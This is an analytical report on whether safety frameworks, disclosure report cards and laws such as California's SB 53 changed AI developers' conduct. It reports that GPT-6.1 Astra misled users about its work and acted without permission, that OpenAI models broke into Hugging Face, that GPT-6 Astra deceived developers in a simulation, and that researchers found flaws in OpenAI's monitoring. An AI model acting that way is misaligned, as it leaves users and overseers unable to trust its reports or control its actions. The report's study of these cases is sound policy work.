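Some of the ten companies had published something. Meta, for example, had a framework, but it promised protection against hacking only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". A strict grader could reject a promise with that exception, while a lenient one could pass any company that published a document by the deadline. The Midas Project took a fairly strict view and considered even OpenAI's and Microsoft's thresholds vague.

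Eight signatories had no framework among the twelve published ones that METR counted in December 2025. Six were among the original sixteen signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu.ai. The other two, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined later. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. These are the clearest broken promises on record, because outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework.

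Other companies published late or disputed that they owed a report:

| Company | What happened | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | It published a draft framework in February 2025 that covered only future models, and the final version on 20 August. It released Grok 4 in July without a model card, which followed in August. | It had said it would revise the draft within three months, but that date passed without an announcement. |
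| Google | It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card on 16 April. | The release was experimental, and a card would follow when the model became generally available. |
| OpenAI | It released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it didn't need one. |

Google's defence is weak because the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google called its most intelligent model, and the White House text contains no exception for experiments. The three-week delay matters because people can misuse a model from the day it comes out. Google's report was also the least detailed of the three that Reed and colleagues later scored.

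OpenAI has a better case for releasing GPT-4.1 without a report. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered models more powerful than the industry's best. According to Wang and colleagues, the version that eight more companies signed that September covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. OpenAI had already released reasoning models stronger than GPT-4.1, so neither version required a report for it. This is more a gap in the commitments than a breach of them, because a company can release a very capable model without a report as long as it already has a better one.

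### Why the report cards disagree

Anthropic scored 80% on Wang and colleagues' indicators, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave it only 34%. That was the highest score among the twelve companies assessed. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%.

Stelling's team at the non-profit SaferAI graded what the frameworks promise, not whether companies keep those promises. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For instance, they asked whether a company states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm, and every company scored below 25% on this. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for *internal audit*, meaning staff who independently check whether colleagues follow the rules.

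This scale rates written commitments, so a company's score doesn't show whether it kept them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their standard is also demanding for a young industry, but immature science can't explain all of the low scores, because a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The study also found that many frameworks say a company "may consider" an action or will act "as appropriate". This wording helps explain why compliance is so hard to judge, since no outsider can show that a company has broken such a promise.

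The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers much more than companies' safety commitments. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Some indicators concern military work, protection for whistleblowers, and deaths that families blame on chatbots. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could decline both and still keep all its commitments. The reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators. The overall grades are therefore best read as seven informed people's opinion of how responsibly each company behaves. The weakened promises to pause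 development counted against four of the companies.

The grades also depend on which model the institute assesses. It concluded that no company had run a trial with human participants on the flagship model under assessment. Anthropic had reported two such trials that April, but they used Claude Mythos Preview, and the institute assessed Claude Opus 4.7.

The annual Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest measure of openness. Its 2025 edition (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, from training data and water use to risk thresholds. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025.

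Much of this sharp fall comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. They also added four low-scoring companies, without which the 2025 average would have been about 49. There are still signs of a real decline. Some companies stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of invited companies that agreed to prepare a report for the index fell from 74% to 30%.

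IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, although it was one of the Seoul signatories without a framework. It discloses a great deal about copyright and energy use, but a company with half its score might disclose more about weapons risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

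The agreement between these studies is weaker confirmation than it appears because they are not fully independent. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, which use the same method. SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute its criteria and evidence on safety frameworks, but the institute's reviewers gave their own grades.

All the studies rely heavily on what companies choose to reveal. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that companies are sharing more information privately, and that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly focus on this. If that continues, scores based on public information could fall even while governments learn more. The Future of Life Institute supplements public documents with its survey, but it can't verify the answers and has to assume they are true.

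### What each developer had disclosed by mid-2026

The institute also compiled what each of the nine companies had published about dangerous capabilities in one of its leading models. These disclosures are a better guide to company transparency than the institute's overall grades, although every company in the top half of the table has since released newer models. The last column gives the reviewers' grade for risk assessment alone.

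| Developer and model | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Published conclusion | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Red-teaming by eleven experts; virology, DNA-screening and sequence-design tasks | Puzzles, known flaws and browser attacks; a network test by the AI Security Institute | Below the higher biological threshold; stronger protections because the lower one was hard to rule out | C+ |
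| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Laboratory troubleshooting, protein and DNA design; outside tests | Puzzles, 15 simulated networks and hardened real software; outside tests | High in both, Critical in neither | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Question sets, expert scenarios and early results from a laboratory trial | Two sets of attack challenges; outside tests | Below both Critical Capability Levels, but above the warning level for cyberattack | C+ |
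| Meta, Muse Spark | Scientific knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting and agent tasks | Puzzles, realistic attacks and social engineering | Biology: high risk before safeguards, moderate or lower after; cyberattack: moderate | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Question sets on biology, chemistry and laboratory protocols | Two existing tests | No risk level | D- |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | A CyberGym score, given as an ordinary measure of ability | None | F |
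| DeepSeek V4; Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max; Mistral Large 3 | None | None | None | F |

Judging by the pages the institute cites, Meta devoted 35 pages to these two dangers, Anthropic 16 and OpenAI 14. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro had about one page, supported by six in a report on the previous model. xAI had two. A longer report isn't necessarily better, and Meta's grade was well below those of the other three despite its 35 pages. But two pages leave little room to explain how testers drew out a model's abilities or what the results meant.

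Even the four detailed reports had gaps. The reviewers found almost no independent review of the companies' own evaluations. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its own staff's use of the model, and it admitted that the testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use". Readers might think worse of OpenAI for this than of competitors that disclosed nothing, although those competitors could be doing the same or worse.

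xAI's card compared Grok 4.1 with other models, but since it gave no risk level, readers couldn't tell whether xAI thought the model had crossed a threshold. One reviewer saw "gaping holes" in the company's assessment, including no results on automated AI research. xAI also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time. Its overall grade was nevertheless lower than its disclosures alone would suggest. It finished below Z.ai and Alibaba, which had published less about dangerous capabilities, partly because reviewers failed it for current harms, such as sexual images that its chatbot made of real people.

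Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their weights. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that models open to independent scrutiny limit the power of a few companies to decide in private what is safe. Outsiders can test a downloadable model without the developer's permission, as the British and American institutes have done with Chinese ones. But this doesn't explain why Mistral published no results itself, and its customers can't choose suitable controls without knowing what the model can do. Companies that release weights can also be transparent. In the transparency index, the five companies with downloadable flagship models scored higher on average than the other eight.

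### How Chinese regulation affects the comparison

American companies often make voluntary promises and publish documents to show that they have kept them. Chinese companies deal more with regulators. They must register their algorithms, pass security assessments before launch and label AI-generated content. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and suspension of the service. These companies may see little reason to also publish a safety framework, and officials may know things about their models that the public doesn't.

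The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of these rules so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by American practices. The reviewers seem to have taken it into account, since they wrote that Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades largely reflected the regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. The rules may therefore have raised these companies' grades while giving them less reason to publish.

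However, the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks or explains how to assess them. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological and chemical weapons among the dangers of large models, but it sets detailed testing requirements only for cyberattack. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends regular safety testing and warns about the spread of weapons knowledge, but companies don't have to follow it. DeepSeek and Alibaba therefore may not have given regulators the weapons test results missing from their public reports. Either company may have run such tests privately or may not have run them.

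DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't sign the Seoul commitments, so they haven't broken them by staying silent. Z.ai signed under the name Zhipu but hasn't published a safety framework. Chinese regulation does little to excuse this, because Shanghai AI Lab published a detailed framework in 2025 under the same national rules.

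## Has disclosure changed what AI developers do?

A developer that keeps a safety commitment may only be doing what it would have done anyway, so researchers need some idea of how it would have behaved without disclosure before they can credit disclosure with a change. They also need to decide what counts as a change. Developers could publish more, test more, make different decisions about their models, or cause less harm, and any of these can happen without the next. For example, a company might publish a long report without running any new tests, or double its testing without changing its decision to release a model.

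### Four kinds of change

Developers publish more about dangerous capabilities than they did three years ago. The number of companies with a safety framework rose from zero before September 2023 to twelve by December 2025. Voluntary promises may not be the only reason, since the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

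Publication also leaves a record of mistakes. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in the change log of GPT-6 Astra's system card that it had corrected the model's scores on a health test because of a misconfiguration.

There are also signs of more testing. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin evaluating its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The programme's rules cover conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication. But companies have reasons to test more capable models regardless of disclosure, and OpenAI's programme began four months after its models broke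 into Hugging Face.

There is very little evidence on whether safety commitments have reduced harm. The closest is Anthropic's bird flu case, in which a researcher doing worrying work got less help because of a kind of classifier that the company had introduced under a policy with a published threshold. But nobody knows whether the researcher would have caused any harm.

Report cards on developers can't show whether disclosure changed their behavior, because they compare companies with a checklist and not with what the same companies would have done without disclosure. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and noted that more than half of the companies had taken part. He may be right, but he has an interest in saying so, and taking part is weak evidence of changed behavior because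 answering a survey is much easier than delaying a model.

### The effect of measuring and the effect of publishing

Someone who compares developers that publish test results with developers that don't test at all might credit publication with fixes that testing alone would have produced. Suppose ten developers each have a filter with a serious flaw. If none of them tests its filter, none finds the flaw or fixes it. If they all test in private, six fix it before release. If they all test and have to publish the results, eight do. Testing accounts for six of those eight fixes, and the publication requirement for the other two.

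The two effects can overlap. If some developers tested only because they had to publish something, publication also contributed to the first six repairs.

A company usually announces a decision at the same time as the results behind it, so the public's reaction to those results can't have caused the decision. The company might have acted because it feared that reaction, as Campa suggested for factories near newspapers, but that is much harder to observe.

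Outside testing can also change a developer's behaviour before the results are public. METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI told METR that it had fixed those affecting systems in use. Publication, rather than testing, led Anthropic to clarify its threshold for automated research after readers pointed out an ambiguity, although the change was to a document and not a model.

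### Three decisions about releases

People who think the voluntary system works often point to these three decisions.

| Model | What the developer found | Decision | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic couldn't rule out that it would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons | Release with stronger filters and security | 22 May 2025, on release |
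| Claude Mythos Preview | It found thousands of unknown flaws in real software | Access for selected organisations only | April 2026, on announcement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | It deceived users more than its predecessor did and more often acted without permission | No release | 28 September 2026, after a newspaper report |

#### Claude Opus 4

A written commitment had the most influence on the Opus 4 decision. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections for any model that the company had not shown to be far enough below the threshold, so uncertainty about a model's capabilities was enough for them to apply.

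Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had also decided to build the protections while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them. The protections included classifiers for weapons questions and more than 100 security controls. For instance, two people had to authorise access to the model's weights, and the company limited how fast data could leave its systems. The weights are a very large file, so limiting outgoing traffic makes theft slower and easier to notice.

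Safeguards like these take time to build, and managers who waited for a worrying test result just before launch would have started too late. The promise's main effect was probably that a rule written long beforehand gave them a reason to start early. But the people who wrote the rule already believed in the danger, and they might have built the same protections without announcing anything.

Commercial interest explains Anthropic's security measures better than it explains the filters. The model weights are among the company's most valuable assets, so it had a commercial reason to guard them. The filters moderately increased computing costs and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Fear of a lawsuit could explain the filters, but not why Anthropic said publicly that it couldn't rule out the danger, since a cautious lawyer might have advised against saying so. Government pressure is a weak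 explanation because no American law required any of this at the time.

#### Claude Mythos Preview

The usual reason given for restricting Mythos is that a model able to find serious flaws may also be able to exploit them (MacRumors, 2026). Selected companies, including Apple, received access, which gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

A published threshold is a poor explanation for this decision, because by July 2026 Anthropic's policy had none for cyberattack. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks do have cyber thresholds, but Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that all three companies reserve their most cyber-capable model versions for approved users. Because the companies behave alike despite different written commitments, the capabilities they measured are a more likely cause than the commitments.

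Anthropic announced its restrictions in April, and OpenAI released Astra in stages in September. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) remarked on the resemblance. Futurum Group thinks the companies decided to restrict access independently, which is doubtful. If OpenAI copied the idea, Anthropic's disclosure influenced a competitor even though no promise required either company to restrict access.

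Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model, though being known for building something too powerful for general sale is also good advertising. It also had reason to fear blame or lawsuits if criminals exploited thousands of unfixed flaws. In June it released Fable 5 to the public with strict classifiers, which suggests that in April it had mainly been waiting for better safeguards.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

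OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of safety concerns. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision later on the day of the report. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company wanted development to be safe both inside the company and after release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

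These are alignment problems, and alignment is not one of the three dangers that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks. But OpenAI had said publicly in August that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. On 1 September, it said that models with Astra's cyber abilities had to meet a very high standard of alignment, because such a model could do damage even if no user meant harm. These statements would have made it hard to defend releasing a less honest successor a month later.

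The decision depended on testing, because managers could not have acted on a fault they hadn't noticed. OpenAI decided before the newspaper reported anything, so publication of the results can't have prompted the decision.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Businesses don't want an agent that lies about whether it has finished the work, and they might sue over one that enters systems without permission. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and GPT-6.2 Astra arrived about seven weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. Political pressure may also have contributed. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined a call for slower development that month.

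### An accident, a threshold and a senator

There is better evidence about the timing of OpenAI's slowdown this summer than about the timing of any of those three decisions. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the slowdown might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI gave two causes for its restrictions, the Hugging Face break-in and the finding that Astra might be Critical. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each use before allowing it to resume. On 7 August, it announced further restrictions together with the finding about Astra. That timing makes the further restrictions hard to explain except as a response to the finding, so they are good evidence that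 a measurement can affect a developer's conduct when a threshold already exists.

TechSpot pointed to a third possible cause, Senator Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action against companies that didn't slow down. OpenAI announced its slowdown just over a week after the threat. The threat can't have caused the restrictions that immediately followed the July break-in, because it came later, but it may have influenced how much OpenAI chose to say about them in August.

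The accident seems to have mattered at least as much as any published test. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest. After the accident, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-using tests with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Two weeks after announcing the slowdown, it was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs.

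OpenAI has delayed a model for testing at least once before. In July 2025 Altman postponed its open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download, to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reported that this was the model's second delay that summer. OpenAI had particular reason for caution because it could not recall the weights once people had copied them.

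### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government forced a much more abrupt change when it ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company had to switch off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

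According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak that essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic watched, the jailbreak revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The government may have known more than it told Anthropic, but Zafar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the government had still not explained the order when the order ended.

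Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. By then, Anthropic had worked with officials on the new classifier that blocks the technique, as Kanchwala reported in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. The government had obtained a specific new safeguard in 18 days.

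It is less clear that the public became safer. If Anthropic was right about its competitors' models, attackers could have used those instead. Companies that relied on the suspended models to find and fix flaws in their software had to manage without them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration in both the cybersecurity and technology industries.

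The suspension is weak evidence for the value of public reporting, because a jailbreak that someone had shared with the government apparently triggered it. Anthropic's own disclosures may have contributed indirectly, since it had publicised the Mythos capabilities that, according to Semafor, prompted regulatory scrutiny. Other developers could conclude that describing a dangerous model candidly leads to regulatory trouble. The order may also have had a political cause. Zafar notes that it followed the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon reaffirmed its own ban on Mythos in September.

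Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no shared scale for rating it. Such a scale would make that kind of process easier, and by September, OpenAI was working with other companies to create one.

### Evidence against an effect

Some developers have relaxed their promises as their models approached the limits. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, about two months before it announced Mythos Preview. In July it narrowed the definition of its threshold for automated research, and in August its private estimate was just below that threshold. A threshold can do little to restrain a company that redefines it when a model gets close, although the July change may have been a fair correction of an unclear rule.

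Stuart Russell, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, said companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra less than three months later suggests his claim was too sweeping.

A bad result doesn't always stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the AI Security Institute had found that, in a simulation, it would write malicious code and invent identities to deceive software developers. OpenAI's own tests had shown a steep fall in misbehaviour since GPT-5.6 Sol. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Transformer, thought this looked like "whack-a-mole", in which a company removes particular bad behaviours without changing what causes them.

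If he is right, measurement mainly changed the things OpenAI was measuring, and surgical report cards had the same problem. There is some evidence of broader improvement. Futurum Group reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers can stay competitive while disclosing very little. Z.ai has no safety framework, yet on a simulated network attack its GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model released less than seven months earlier.

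### What an optimist and a sceptic could conclude

An optimist would emphasise that the companies made sacrifices to be cautious. OpenAI gave up a finished model and put its largest training run on hold. Anthropic paid for filters before it knew whether it needed them. A public promise may have most of its effect inside a company, where it gives safety staff an argument and managers a reason to fund safeguards early. Outsiders would seldom see this effect, because a filter that a developer quietly fixes to avoid bad press doesn't make the news.

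A sceptic would reply that these companies tested their models, disliked what they found and had ordinary business reasons to be careful. The delays were short; OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after restricting it. Companies changed promises that threatened something more important to them, such as the freedom to keep up with competitors. They also choose which decisions to announce, so the public is more likely to hear about a model a company held back than one it released over its staff's objections.

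There is stronger evidence that testing changes developers' decisions than that publishing the results does. Test results changed OpenAI's treatment of two models within two months. None of the three release decisions depended on anyone outside the company reading a published result, although the prospect of publication may have influenced all of them. OpenAI now wants more than promises from individual companies, and on 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards in its *People must remain in control of the future*.

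### How researchers could test the effect

Researchers could use a legal reporting duty that applies to some developers and not to others. They would compare how much each group's conduct changes when the duty begins, as Bennear and Olmstead did with water suppliers. Suppose outside testers look for serious flaws in every new model's safeguards, and the researchers record how often the developer fixes them all before release. They might find this:

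| Developers | Before the duty | After the duty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 8 of 20 releases (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | +30 points |
| Not covered | 6 of 20 releases (30%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | +15 points |

The uncovered developers' improvement is an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Subtracting it leaves an effect of 15 points.

With so few releases, the 95% confidence interval would run from a reduction of 27 points to an increase of 57, so the duty could have done harm, nothing or a great deal of good. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 15 points, the researchers would need about 317 releases in each of the four groups. Both calculations are too optimistic because they treat releases as independent. Five models from one company, with the same managers and safety team, provide less information than five models from five companies.

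Rapid change weakens the comparison further. A law usually covers the largest developers, which also have the most capable models and the most publicity. If the duty had begun in July 2026, researchers would have struggled to separate its effect from that of the break-ins, which involved several of the same companies. Covered developers may also improve before the deadline, and uncovered ones may copy them, both of which would make the law's effect look smaller than it is. A reporting duty also reveals conduct that was previously hidden, so outsiders would have to test covered and uncovered developers in the same way before and after it begins, instead of relying on what each company reports.

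A study of individual flaws could be much larger and would separate the effect of publishing results from the effect of measuring them. Suppose independent testers find 200 ways past several developers' filters and report all of them privately to the developers. For a random half, the testers also warn the developer that in 60 days they will announce whether it has fixed the flaw, without revealing how the attack works. Because the developers know about every flaw, a difference in repair rates would be due to the prospect of publicity. If they would fix 50% of the flaws without the warning and 70% with it, a study with about 93 flaws in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

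Such a study would reveal more about repairs than about whether publicity can stop a profitable release. It could also underestimate the effect, because one new classifier may block attacks from both groups. Testers could reduce that problem by assigning all attacks that rely on a similar trick to the same group, but they would then need more flaws.

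## What changes when the law requires reporting?

California began requiring safety frameworks and public reports from the largest AI developers on 1 January 2026. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Illinois's law takes effect that day too, but it doesn't require frameworks until 2028. The European Union's rules for the riskiest models took effect in August 2025. The table below compares the four systems. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* give the text of those states' laws, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* summarises New York's.

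| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU code of practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same limits, for models with a link to New York; universities are exempt | Same limits as California | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the EU presumes above 10^25 calculations |
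| What the company publishes | A safety framework; with each new model, a summary of risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' role | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| What only the authority sees | Incident reports; summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models, normally every three months | Same | Same, plus any unredacted audit report the state holds | The full framework and model reports |
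| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Audits | None | None | Yearly, by an independent auditor | No yearly audit, but outside evaluators test models, with some exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
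| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The EU's code is voluntary. Independent experts wrote it to describe one way of complying with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Meta declined to sign the code, but companies that don't sign must still show that they meet the Act's requirements.

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million in California and $600 million in the EU. New York originally set its limits at $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

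The state laws also cover only risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". The laws therefore seem to exclude mass persuasion and even a devastating cyberattack if a criminal directs the model throughout. The EU code covers both cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

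### Which promises became duties

Much of SB 53 takes a promise from the White House or Seoul commitments and makes it enforceable.

| Earlier promise | Duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Explain changes to it in public | Publish important changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Report on each significant new model | Publish the report no later than the model's release |
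| Explain whether outsiders help assess the risks | State how far outside evaluators took part |
| Withhold only sensitive details | Describe and justify redactions, and keep the original text for five years |
| Hold back a model whose risk stays too high | None, unless the company's own framework says so |

The duty to describe redactions fixes a weakness in the Seoul text, which let companies omit information without telling anyone. But the state laws have no equivalent of the strongest Seoul promise, which is not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't make it safe enough. The EU code comes closer, because signatories commit to proceeding only if they judge the risks acceptable, though they set the criteria themselves.

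Under SB 53, a company still writes most of the policy it has to follow. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as thresholds and the security of model weights, but doesn't set the thresholds. Suppose one developer promises that its filter will block 95% of dangerous requests before release, and another promises "appropriate safeguards". If both filters block 80%, the first developer could face a fine and the second probably couldn't, even though the first made the more useful promise.

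A developer can also rewrite its policy under SB 53 if it publishes its reasons. The law was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause in February 2026.

### A break-in that companies didn't have to report

OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California considered the incident below the law's reporting threshold.

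Under the law, developers must report theft of model weights or loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must report other harm only if it results from one of the catastrophic risks that the law defines. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in was serious, but it caused far less than a billion dollars of damage.

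Whether a company has to report at all matters more than how quickly it must report. Illinois has a shorter deadline, but that wouldn't have helped, because Illinois uses the same definition.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but perhaps not an escape in which a model reached the internet and did nothing there.

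Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California had been wrong to settle for the narrower law. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required audits and a way to shut models down, and would have imposed liability for catastrophic harm, as Lawfare explains. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

### Alleged breaches and a lawsuit

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will assess each new model for four risks (cyberattack, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and place it in one of three tiers for each risk. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

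SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks and to publish a summary of the assessments they make under them. If OpenAI assigned the tiers without publishing them, its reports look incomplete. If it never assigned them, it doesn't seem to have followed its framework.

OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied, and said its approach was based on its older Preparedness Framework. This defence is reasonable for cyberattack, where OpenAI had rated Astra Critical under that framework. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which would be at most $3 million for three violations.

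In late September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena over the break-in (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). That week he also said his office was "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also mentions reports of a federal investigation into several developers.

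California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the suit blames the Hugging Face break-in on this lack of safeguards. The suit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

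States could sue companies for deception and public nuisance long before SB 53, so the lawsuit is better evidence that safety claims carry legal risk than that the new reporting duties work.

### More detail or more caution?

Nobody appears to have systematically compared frameworks from before and after SB 53, and the individual examples are mixed. Several companies published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. OpenAI's new document covers manipulation and loss of control, which its older framework doesn't track.

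Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and described the goals in its new roadmap as "not hard commitments". It said it dropped the pause because of what its competitors might do, though fear of liability could explain the roadmap's wording. Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording was already common before SB 53, but the law gives companies another reason to use it.

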